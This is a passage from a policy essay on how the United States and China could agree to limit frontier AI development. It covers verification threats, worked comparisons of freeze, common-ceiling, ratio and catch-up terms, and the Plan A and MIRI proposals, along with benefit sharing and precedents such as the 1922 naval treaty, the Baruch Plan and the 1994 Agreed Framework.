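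One threat is the spread of chips. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and relatively few large data centres hold most of the computing power, but smuggling and secret stockpiles would make the chips much harder to count. Another threat is algorithmic progress, which could let a secret project manage with far fewer chips. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls 3- to 60-fold each year. At the higher rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 28 in two years. An agreement that allowed AI research to continue would have to keep lowering its limit and monitor ever smaller groups of chips.

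The third threat is the creation of a model that is too dangerous to use. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a small group of chips can run it afterwards. The best freely downloadable models are about one terabyte, which fits on a single disk, so a government could delete a dangerous model and still be unable to prove to a rival that no copy remained. Barnett puts in this category models that can automate much of AI research, and Gan's example freezes AI at about that level. If Barnett is right, inspectors under such a freeze would have to check how each country used its existing models as well as whether it trained new ones.

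Barnett also judges how easily governments could reverse each kind of loss.

| How hard to reverse | Examples |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Difficult | Chips spread beyond governments' reach; training divided among many small sites; economies that depend on AI |
| Reversible | States that refuse inspections; AI companies' political influence; weak enforcement |

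Barnett works for MIRI, which favours a halt, and his most worrying cases depend on how fast algorithms improve, which researchers estimate very differently. Some things could also become easier with time, since engineers may build better tools for monitoring chips and an accident could persuade governments that now see little danger. Barnett counts the refusal of inspections as a reversible problem. He recommends tracking chips and protecting the ability to monitor them now, before governments agree on any limit, because those steps cost relatively little today and would be much harder later.

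## What limits could unequal powers both accept?

Barnett warns that limits on AI become harder to enforce each year, which is a reason for the United States and China not to wait until they are equal. If they agreed sooner, they would have to choose terms while one was ahead. They could freeze both countries at their current levels, set one ceiling for both, fix a ratio between them, or let the country that is behind catch up before both stop.

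### Four kinds of terms

Suppose the leader has 80 units of compute and the follower, six months behind, has 8. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* puts the American and Chinese shares of world compute at 80 and 8 per cent at the start of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed slowdown. Spending is similarly lopsided. Chan told Congress that Alibaba planned to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

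Without a treaty, each country doubles its compute every year and uses half of it for research. As in Gan's example, the follower's own research moves it at a fifth of the leader's full speed, and copying closes about 13 per cent of the remaining gap each month. If a treaty changes a country's research compute, its research speed changes in proportion to the square root of that compute, the rule Parrack used. The example ignores the extra speed that new chips would bring.

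1. *Freeze.* Neither country trains anything better than its own best model, and neither adds chips.
2. *Common ceiling.* Neither trains anything better than the leader's present best model. Both can keep adding chips.
3. *Ratio.* The leader may use 10 units of compute for frontier research and the follower 6, a ratio of 5:3. Both can keep adding chips to serve customers.
4. *Catch-up.* The leader stops improving its models and adding chips until the follower has drawn level in both, and then both stop.

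The table shows each side's position after two years. It measures progress and the gap in months of work at the leader's full speed.

| Terms | Leader's progress | Remaining gap | Compute (leader, follower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 24 months | 6 months | 320, 32 |
| Freeze | None | 6 months | 80, 8 |
| Common ceiling | None | None after month 12 | 320, 32 |
| Ratio of 5:3 | 12 months | About 2 months | 320, 32 |
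| Catch-up | None | None after month 12 | 80, 32 |

Under a freeze, the leader keeps its whole lead and the follower gains only the assurance that the gap won't grow. A follower that expects the leader to pull away might accept that, but one that expects to catch up would not. A common ceiling gives the follower equally good models within a year and lets the leader run ten times as many copies. Each government could present the ceiling to its public as a success.

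Although a 5:3 ratio favours the leader, the leader loses two-thirds of its lead, because its research compute falls by three-quarters while the follower's grows by half and the follower keeps copying. Even a 10:1 ratio, which would preserve the present imbalance in compute, cuts the gap to about three months if the leader gets 10 units and the follower 1. To hold a six-month gap under the 5:3 terms, the leader would also have to reduce copying by about 70 per cent. The ratio of compute is therefore a poor guide to the ratio of capability it will produce.

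The leader gives up the most under the catch-up terms. The follower matches the leader's models after a year, but would need about 16 months beyond the two years in the table to match its compute. If the agreement collapsed at that point, the leader would no longer be ahead in either.

### The naval ratios of 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty, signed on 6 February 1922, set a fixed ratio for the capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) of five countries. The United States and Britain each accepted a limit of 525,000 tons and Japan accepted 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy accepted 175,000 tons each. With a few exceptions, the five countries also agreed to build no new capital ships for ten years.

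Japan's navy had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage, not 60. Its planners believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific had to be at least one and a half times as strong as the defending fleet. The American fleet would have been 1.43 times as strong as Japan's at 70 per cent, but was 1.67 times as strong at 60 per cent.

Japan gave way partly because the navy already took about a third of the government's budget. Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister who led the delegation, thought Japan would lose an unlimited building race and end up with a much smaller share than 60 per cent. American codebreakers were also reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams, so the Americans knew that Tokyo would settle for 60 per cent and held out for it.

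In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. A fleet far from a well-defended base loses much of its strength, so this promise arguably made Japan safer than another 52,500 tons of battleships would have. The treaty also did not limit the numbers of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and Japan built many of them. Like the SALT I freeze, the treaty combined unequal numbers in one category with advantages elsewhere.

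Many Japanese officers still regarded the ratio as a humiliation. In 1930 a second treaty, signed in London, extended limits to smaller warships and allowed Japan close to 70 per cent of the American total in those classes. The government signed over the naval staff's objections, and that November a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who later died of his wounds. After the army seized Manchuria in 1931, opponents of the treaties gained control of the navy. The United States had built fewer ships than it was allowed, but in March 1934 Congress authorised construction up to the treaty limits, which would change the actual balance. Later that year, Japan asked to replace the ratio with a common upper limit for all navies, and Britain and the United States refused.

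According to Finke, the treaty let any signatory leave after about 14 years without giving a reason, on two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. Leaving did not bring Japan equality. By 1941 its planners expected their navy to fall from about 70 per cent of American strength to about 30 per cent by 1944, which was one argument in Tokyo for attacking in 1941. Kato had been right that the ratio held back the United States, the stronger industrial power, more than it held back Japan.

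A weaker country can accept a smaller share for years if it gets something that makes that share enough for its own defence. For China, that might be limits on missile defences and submarine tracking. But a published ratio gives the agreement's opponents in the weaker country a simple grievance. An AI lead is also much harder to measure than battleships were to count.

### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, both countries first declare their compute and halt all new training. After long negotiations, they resume training under a rule that companies must publish their algorithms, though not the trained models.

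Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a plan in which the two governments would jointly supervise the few companies that design and make AI chips, find an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and move them to data centres that both could inspect. The project estimates that a government secretly using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. From the early 2030s, both countries would raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, they would stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts and spend roughly ten years working out how to make stronger AI safe.

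Plan A therefore combines a common ceiling with catch-up. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote it, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that other companies and countries should be able to catch up to the frontier, and that slower, open research would allow this without a separate rule. According to Forethought, by 2040 the American share of compute would fall from 80 to 35 per cent and the Chinese share would rise from 8 to 20 per cent, reducing the American advantage from 10:1 to less than 2:1. The AI Futures Project therefore expects China to sign, because Beijing is losing the race and an enforced tie would improve its position.

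Washington's reason to sign would have to be fear of AI itself. Kokotajlo compares the plan to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the leading power also restrained itself, but he thinks an AI leader has more to fear from its own technology. AI could help a president become a dictator at home, or it could turn on its owner. A president cannot easily use nuclear weapons to take power that way, and they are very unlikely to turn on their owner. An American government that doubted both dangers of AI would see mostly disadvantages in signing.

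Forethought is sympathetic to Plan A but worries that it would strengthen China. If the agreement failed, China would start a new race with far more compute and with algorithms as good as America's. Disabling each other's new data centres would undo only the gain in compute. Forethought's main objection is that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033, so a race after a collapse could run 25 times as fast as one today. It leans towards stopping the growth of compute instead and letting software improve slowly. That would also keep the ratio of American to Chinese compute near its starting level, which might make the limit easier for Washington to accept and harder for Beijing.

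### The MIRI draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a much lower ceiling that could last for decades. Their draft for MIRI would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations in total, and would require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 took about four times the upper limit. Any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 for 16 in 2025, or the equivalent, would have to be in a monitored data centre.

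The draft also bans research into better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year, a developer could match R1 under the ceiling after about 15 months. The United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's governing council, and each could run its own checks on the other.

These rules are formally equal but would have unequal effects. Countries could keep using existing models considered safe, so the United States would keep its better models and most of the chips to run them on. In the short term, the result looks more like the freeze in the worked example than the common ceiling. Scher and colleagues still list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks, presumably because the United States could no longer use its chips to extend it. They accept this because they consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous. They estimate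 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

### How the agreement ends

Temporary terms are easier to accept than permanent ones, but the end date can favour one side. Finke surveyed eight families of treaties, including the naval treaty, and found none that specified what would count as achieving its purpose. The treaties mostly regulated how a dissatisfied party could leave.

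For AI, Finke recommends a five-year limit on training compute, while a new organisation proposes the safety conditions for raising it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could withdraw with four months' notice. Finke expects the choice of conditions to depend on the size of the capability gap. A leader that is far ahead and mainly worried about safety can wait for conditions that measure the danger accurately, even if they are harder to verify. When the gap is small, both sides are likely to prefer a simple test.

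Finke bases the four months on how quickly an outside country could build a large data centre, since the fastest build so far took about that long. This reasoning suits a treaty threatened by a third country that is catching up, but it suits the United States and China less well. After two years of the common ceiling in the worked example, their models are equal but the leader has ten times as much compute. If the agreement then ended, the leader could do research about three times as fast, so the follower would want a long notice period or a say in when the limit ends.

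States can also use a notice period to prepare for the end of the limits. Finke warns that companies expecting a fixed term to end would prepare during its last months. In October 1934, two months before Japan gave notice, its navy asked its designers for a battleship far above the treaty limit. It began building the *Yamato* in November 1937, less than a year after the limits lapsed.

### Would either government sign?

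Friedman argues that Plan A confuses a shared interest with a bargain both sides could accept. Terms that would attract Beijing, such as American algorithms and time to catch up, would repel Washington, while a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Friedman also thinks Chinese leaders could understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI they control to stronger AI under international inspection. An American president could not impose the plan alone, because private companies own the laboratories and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent.

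Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists "America would never do it" and "China would never do it" among the most common objections, and answers both with "Not with that attitude." Many of the objections come in opposing pairs, which he takes as a sign that the plan is doing something right. But the same pattern would appear if no terms were acceptable to both governments. The plan's supporters do not claim that it is likely to happen, and Rodriguez and Cox report that the people who wrote it put the chance of something like it at 5 to 20 per cent.

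*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a LessWrong post, argues that Plan A details how the two countries would monitor each other and how each could disable the other's data centres, but not how they would settle a disagreement before resorting to that. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think it is safe and American ones want to ban it. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. The post contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures are meant to produce different results from a contest of strength. It doubts that any procedure would suit both governments, since each would object to one that let it lose.

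A reply from Plan A's side argues that open research and a credible penalty would improve on the present even without such procedures, and invites better ideas. That is fair but incomplete, because the lack of a procedure matters most to the weaker party. If bargaining strength settles every dispute, that party needs to know before it signs how much strength it will have in ten years.

The post also argues that China would probably feel no need for a deal. China leads in batteries, robots and electricity generation, and its leaders may never believe that an eight-month lead in AI could be decisive. The reply concedes that this would weaken the argument for China signing. Chinese officials may also draw their own lesson from the Cold War. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts a conversation about American and Soviet nuclear coordination in which a counterpart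 in Beijing answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

### Threatening to throttle China

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place. They want Washington to be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. The most direct way to throttle Chinese AI would be to cut off chips, chipmaking equipment and access to American models, and Washington could add wider trade restrictions. If they are right about China, no deal can include a permanent freeze or a ratio that keeps China behind for good.

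The worked example shows how the threat could help. Without an agreement, if American controls halved the rate of copying, the gap would grow from six months to almost 11 in two years. Beijing might then prefer even a temporary freeze to no deal, and would have a strong reason to accept a common ceiling. But the threat could also provoke the attack or sabotage discussed earlier, so it would have to come with terms acceptable to Beijing and a believable promise to lift the controls.

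Washington's recent record makes the threat less believable. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling some AI chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and that December it approved sales of the more capable H200 (Bauerle Danzman, 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*). Trump seems to have received nothing from China for the December decision (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The tighter rules of November 2026 make the threat more believable, but Beijing has seen Washington loosen controls before.

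The threat of a cut-off also loses force as China replaces American chips. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Beijing has signalled that it will make customers keep using Huawei's products, with foreign chips filling the gaps. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* reports that in September 2025 China's internet regulator again told companies not to buy Nvidia chips. Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's, so a cut-off could hurt China badly for several years, but it would also speed up the switch to Chinese chips.

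China can retaliate faster because it refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. When Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 per cent in April 2025, Beijing imposed tariffs of its own and began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. Some car factories ran short of rare-earth magnets within weeks, and in May the two governments cut most of the new tariffs. In October, Beijing announced wider rare-earth controls after Washington extended its export blacklist to companies owned by blacklisted firms. According to TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025), both sides then suspended these measures.

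Washington has therefore already tried threatening to throttle trade in general, and it backed down within weeks. A narrower threat has held up better. Sehgal and Harrison (2025), in *Drawing The Geopolitical Boundaries Around AI*, note that the October truce left American controls on AI chips untouched. China had enough leverage to remove a new restriction but not the old ones. Washington would probably do best to threaten to cut off only chips and access to models, and to build up its own supply of rare earths first.

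Kokotajlo now favours a different order, in which the United States regulates its own companies first and then invites China to match it. He expects an American slowdown to slow China too, because China would have less to copy. This would avoid a trade war, but it would use up some of the American lead before the talks began.

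## What could a leader offer others for giving up frontier AI?

To get an agreement, Washington could threaten to cut off chips, but it could also offer payment. A country that stops developing frontier AI, or never starts, gives up income, military options and some independence. The leader could compensate it with part of the income from AI, which writers on AI governance call benefit sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines the term as efforts to speed up other countries' access to the economic and social benefits of AI.

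Some supporters think sharing is fair because everyone bears some of the risk from AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes this argument but adds that many international agreements work more like a purchase. The Nagoya Protocol, for example, can crudely be seen as payment for access to countries' genetic resources. In an AI agreement, the leader would pay others for restraint.

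### What a leader could share

| Benefit | Can the leader take it back? | Does it help the recipient build frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | It can stop future payments | Only if the recipient can buy chips with it |
| Access to finished models | Yes, at once | Somewhat, through distillation |
| Compute | Cloud access yes, exported chips hardly | A great deal |
| A share in a joint project | Depends on who holds the data centres | A great deal, if members learn the methods |
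| A say in decisions | Depends on the voting rules | No |

A leader could offer money, which recipients can spend on whatever they need most. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Governments could instead tax AI companies and increase foreign aid, or buy shares in them and pass on the dividends. Such promises have a poor record. In 2023 only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and promised the excess to a non-profit, but it reportedly planned to drop the cap (Dennis et al.).

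Access to finished models is easy to grant and withdraw, but it is worth little to people who can't get online or afford a subscription. About a third of the world's population has no reliable internet connection. In January 2025 a paid ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries.

Compute can be used for almost any kind of AI work, including work that an agreement forbids. A leader that provides compute through the cloud can check what customers are doing and cut them off, but it loses most of that control if it exports the chips.

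A joint project could combine several of these benefits. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes that states develop advanced AI together under a treaty and share the benefits among members. States that would otherwise be bystanders would gain some influence over the technology. The consortium would recruit researchers from many countries but would have to screen them for security. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would build or buy AI systems and distribute them to countries that companies serve poorly. It could also reduce rivalry by giving states a legitimate way to obtain powerful AI, though this is more speculative.

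The leader could offer other countries a say in decisions about AI, which need not cost it any money. Few countries have a say now. A United Nations report covering seven recent international AI governance initiatives outside the UN system found that only the G7 countries had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none.

### When would a follower accept?

A follower has to compare a promise with its chances in a race. Suppose that everything AI will bring is worth 1. The follower should accept a deal if

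(chance of surviving under the deal) × (chance that the leader keeps its promise) × (share promised) > (chance of surviving a race) × (share expected from racing)

Suppose the follower has a 0.9 chance of surviving under the deal and 0.6 in a race, and expects a 0.3 share if it survives the race. It thinks the leader has an even chance of keeping its promise. Racing is worth 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 to the follower, and the deal is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 times the promised share, so the leader has to promise more than 0.4. If the follower were certain that the leader would keep its promise, a share above 0.2 would be enough, so distrust doubles the share the leader has to promise.

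| Change to the example | Share the leader must promise |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| The promise is certain | 20% |
| The promise has a 20% chance of being kept | More than everything |
| The follower has an 85% chance of surviving a race | 57% |
| The follower expects half the gains from racing | 67% |

If the leader has the same chances of survival and expects 0.7 from racing, racing is worth 0.42 to it, so it gains from a deal that promises the follower less than about 0.53. Both sides would then accept a promise between 0.40 and 0.53. Governments that fear AI less need more trust to reach a deal. If both put the chance of surviving a race at 0.85, the leader would offer at most 0.34, while the follower would demand 0.57. With complete trust, the follower would settle for 0.28, and a deal would be possible again.

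### Middle powers

The calculation is different for a distant follower such as Brazil. The United States and China will probably race or hold back whatever Brazil does, so its chance of survival is about the same whether it accepts or refuses the leader's offer. It should accept if the promised share, multiplied by the chance that the leader keeps its promise, exceeds the share it would expect from its own frontier programme. If it expected 1 per cent from that programme and thought the leader had a 50 per cent chance of keeping its promise, it would need a promise of more than 2 per cent.

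Most middle powers would be giving up an option they could not afford to use. In early 2025 Dennis and colleagues listed the United States and China as the main states with frontier developers, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to join them. Middle powers would matter more once the two leaders had stopped. Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's proposed halt, estimate that the next closest country would catch up with the paused frontier in a couple of years. Their proposal would offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and impose sanctions if those incentives were not enough.

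*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a fuller bargain, in which members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep chips and dangerous models from states outside the agreement. Sharing would compensate members for the burden of the rules. Each recipient could choose among cheaper access to models, help with adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training for its own experts, and cash. The United States and its allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain, so expelling a member would be a serious penalty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) makes a related proposal, in which states would need a certificate of compliance and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

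American think tanks have recommended narrower offers. The Carnegie Endowment suggested in 2025 that Washington use chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states". CNAS (2025) recommended helping partners get useful AI applications so that they would have less reason to want their own frontier compute. It also supported data centres in the Gulf, with safeguards to stop Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates from overtaking the United States in compute.

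The leader's offer is worth less if the recipient can get the same thing elsewhere. Nearly all leading Chinese models are free to download, so a government that wants good AI for its hospitals may not need to accept American conditions. O'Keefe expects Chinese aid to come with fewer conditions, and concludes that the leader would have to offer ambitious benefits.

The satellite organisation Intelsat shows that allies will accept a minority share. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built a global communications satellite system alone in the early 1960s, but wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realised that they lacked the technology, and negotiated for the best terms they could get. Under the 1964 agreements, the United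 States had 60.1 per cent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent, so the Americans had to win some European support. Members received satellite service, a return on their investment, and free access to inventions and technical data.

The United States also promised to renegotiate, and the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped its share of the votes at 40 per cent. It kept that promise when it needed the allies involved and the technology could not give it lasting dominance. The Soviet Union was not a founding member of Intelsat and launched a small rival system in 1971. Intelsat's pricing rules kept charges low in developing countries, but such benefits depended partly on Washington's reason for supporting the organisation. The end of the Cold War weakened that reason, and the members privatised Intelsat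 in 2001.

### What would China want?

China would lose much more than a middle power would by giving up frontier AI. Its companies already sell models close to the frontier, and if China expects to catch up, it can hope to gain a larger share by racing.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively proposes a project, modelled on Intelsat, in which the United States and a group of allies would build artificial general intelligence together. Any outside country that stopped training frontier models would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and some of the shares. The plan reserves 10 per cent of the shares for these countries, half divided equally and half by population. If every country qualified, China, with about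 17 per cent of the world's people, would get about 0.9 per cent. That is far below the 40 per cent in the worked example, so the other benefits would have to make up the difference.

China could also join and buy some of the 23 per cent set aside for later members. Even if China bought the full 23 per cent, the United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and could decide most questions alone. The United States and the other founders would together have 67 per cent, just over the two-thirds needed for major decisions. These terms might suit Canada, but they would give China almost no control over a technology it had agreed not to build itself.

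*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a hypothetical bargain in which the leader makes concessions. An American company builds AI that can do almost all remote work, and the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. China fears that the United States will use this AI to reach superintelligence, and threatens war. The two governments then agree that China may verify that American development is moving slowly. Most of the monitoring applies to the United States, because China has little compute. China might also receive access to the previous generation of American models, or a direct share of American economic growth.

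In the story, China does not have to stop its own AI work. The American concessions would secure peace, and the benefits would make it easier for China to accept being behind. China gets these terms because it can threaten war, which a middle power cannot credibly do.

Offering access to older models is worth more the further ahead the leader is. DeepSeek V4 Pro was already about as good as GPT-5, so access to that older American model would have added little. In Scher and Thiergart's story, the leader may be so far ahead that even its previous model would transform the Chinese economy. Any access would be new, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded China from their services in January 2025. Access would also make it easier for China to distill the leader's models.

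Dennis and colleagues think a dominant United States might offer a rival restricted benefits to signal that it would respect the rival's basic economic and security interests. They expect this to be politically harder than sharing with friends. The United States already gives China data on objects in orbit to prevent satellite collisions, which would harm both countries. The data does little to help China overtake the United States. AI tools for detecting epidemics or finding software flaws might have similar appeal, though tools that find flaws also help attackers.

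### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In 1946 Washington made an early, unsuccessful offer of benefits in exchange for restraint. That March, a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, published a plan written by advisers under David Lilienthal, a public administrator. Many of its ideas came from Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb.

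The Acheson-Lilienthal report argued that inspectors could never police a simple ban on atomic weapons, because the same plants served peaceful and military purposes. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Governments would keep the safer work, such as research with small reactors. A government that ran its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever purpose it claimed. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so a government that seized the plants on its soil would know that others could seize theirs.

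Bernard Baruch, the financier President Harry Truman chose to present the American proposal, added penalties to it. On 14 June he told the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that punishment for violators must be certain, and that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system of control was working.

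The order of these steps suited the United States, which would still have its bombs while other countries opened their territory to uranium surveys and stopped their own programmes. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would first ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect, then work out controls. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not go into force against Soviet opposition.

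Moscow had other reasons to refuse. It expected the authority to have a pro-American majority, and without a veto it could not have blocked punishment. Stalin had also made the bomb a top priority after Hiroshima, and many historians doubt that he would have given it up on any terms. In terms of the inequality, he had little faith in the promise and expected a large share from racing, so almost no offer would have been enough. The American plan also delivered its most important benefit, American disarmament, only at the end, a weakness that an AI leader could avoid.

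### Help in return for a promise

President Eisenhower tried a more modest exchange in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. He proposed that governments give nuclear material to an international agency, which would put it to peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. The United States supplied research reactors to dozens of countries and trained their scientists, in return for promises not to use the help to make weapons.

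The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 extended this bargain to most of the world. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, Article IV recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy and committed members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Article VI committed all members, including the five with recognised arsenals, to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states could have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

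Article IV probably explains only part of that success. West Germany and Japan could renounce the bomb because American nuclear weapons protected them, and in the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop work that might have led to one. For many middle powers, protection was therefore the most important benefit. Dennis and colleagues write that the treaty's inequality has caused lasting resentment, and O'Keefe notes that some developing countries think the IAEA's aid has fallen short of its promises. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses a similar treaty for AI and raises the question of how to reward those who join.

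Help with civilian nuclear programs sometimes led to weapons. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but in 1974 it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from the reactor and called the test a peaceful explosion.

Researchers disagree about how typical India was. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they then faced a security threat. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a similar pattern for the IAEA's technical aid. Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire the bomb. He argued that a civilian programme makes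 a secret weapons effort easier to detect and gives a country more to lose from sanctions.

The findings are compatible because the studies measure different things. Training and research equipment give the recipient lasting skills, while a power station that depends on foreign fuel gives the supplier leverage over the recipient. Some governments may also have sought help because they already wanted a bomb, so the link between help and weapons may not be entirely causal. For AI, the comparison favours sharing finished models rather than chips and training methods. But a country can distil a finished model to train its own, whereas using a reactor's electricity does not teach it how to build a reactor.

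### The Agreed Framework, 1994

The closest precedent for compensating a country for halting a programme is the Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed in Geneva on 21 October 1994. North Korea froze a working reactor that could produce plutonium for bombs, two larger ones under construction, and the plant that extracted plutonium from used fuel. The United States promised to organise a consortium to build two modern power reactors, of a type less suited to making bomb material, by a target date of 2003. Until then North Korea would receive 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year. The two governments also agreed to move towards normal relations.

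Its designers avoided the fault in the Baruch Plan by dividing the exchange into steps. The oil shipments and the freeze began early. North Korea had to account fully for its past plutonium before it received the key nuclear parts for the new reactors, and it did not have to finish dismantling its old reactors until the new ones were complete.

Both sides fell short of their commitments. Weeks after the signing, Republicans won control of Congress, and many of them disliked the deal. Oil shipments often arrived late, and the consortium did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea had secretly bought uranium-enrichment technology through a Pakistani network. After Washington confronted it in October 2002, the consortium stopped the oil, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted its reactor. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving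 the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

The freeze still stopped North Korea's plutonium production for eight years, and the two larger reactors never operated. It lasted that long partly because North Korea had kept its old reactor and could restart it if the benefits stopped. That protected North Korea if the United States broke its promise, but it also meant that the delay the United States had gained could end within months.

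### Can the leader make its promise binding?

A follower could reasonably put the chance that the leader will deliver what it promised at one half. In 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil, and Russia seized Crimea 20 years later. In 2018 the United States left its nuclear agreement with Iran while inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping within the limits. The commitment problem would add to the doubt, since a leader in AI would be growing stronger.

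Accepting benefits can weaken the recipient's position. Dennis and colleagues warn that once a country has built its public services around foreign AI, the leader could threaten to withdraw it. The leader might also forbid the recipient to develop competing models, or require it to use the leader's cloud services. It could also restrict trade that would have happened anyway, then offer to lift the restriction as a benefit. Beijing could see an offer to relax chip controls in return for a slowdown this way.

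The leader, by contrast, worries that sharing will help the follower catch up faster and tempt it to race, as in the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. O'Keefe also warns that a recipient might leave the agreement and keep the chips or models. Benefits therefore have to help recipients but be useless to a country that defects.

These two fears conflict. A benefit that the leader cannot take back reassures the follower, but the follower also keeps that benefit if it cheats. The United States could not take back exported chips if it changed its mind, but the chips would be valuable in a breakout. Access to a model on American computers would be of little use in a breakout, but Washington could end it quickly. Money paid in advance is probably the best compromise, because the leader cannot easily recover it and it does not directly add to AI capability. It would work less well with China, which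 is already rich and could spend the money on its own chip industry.

A leader could also offer shares in its AI companies, but these would be less secure. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes wide international ownership of the companies that build advanced AI, with measures to reduce the risk that a government seizes foreigners' shares. This would give many countries a claim on the profits without creating a joint state project. But the protection would depend mainly on American law, which Congress could change.

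The follower could instead keep the means to restart. Suppose that in the worked example China keeps its chips in monitored data centres and, if the leader broke its promise, could still race late and expect 0.2 of the gains, with the same 0.6 chance of surviving. A broken promise would then leave China with 0.12 instead of nothing, and the share the leader has to promise would fall from 0.40 to about 0.27. As with North Korea, the follower could also leave this deal more easily.

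Forethought would limit the leader's power to break its promise. Its plan places half of the joint project's data centres in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and gives every founding country's leaders access to switches that can disable the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use a stolen copy unless two-thirds of the founders agreed to unlock it. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over once the project has built artificial general intelligence.

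China would have no switch under this plan, because it would not be a founder. If China demanded one as a condition of stopping, the United States would have to let a rival shut down data centres on American soil. That would make the promise much harder to break, but it would expose both governments to the same risks of false alarms and misuse as Plan A's destruction clause.
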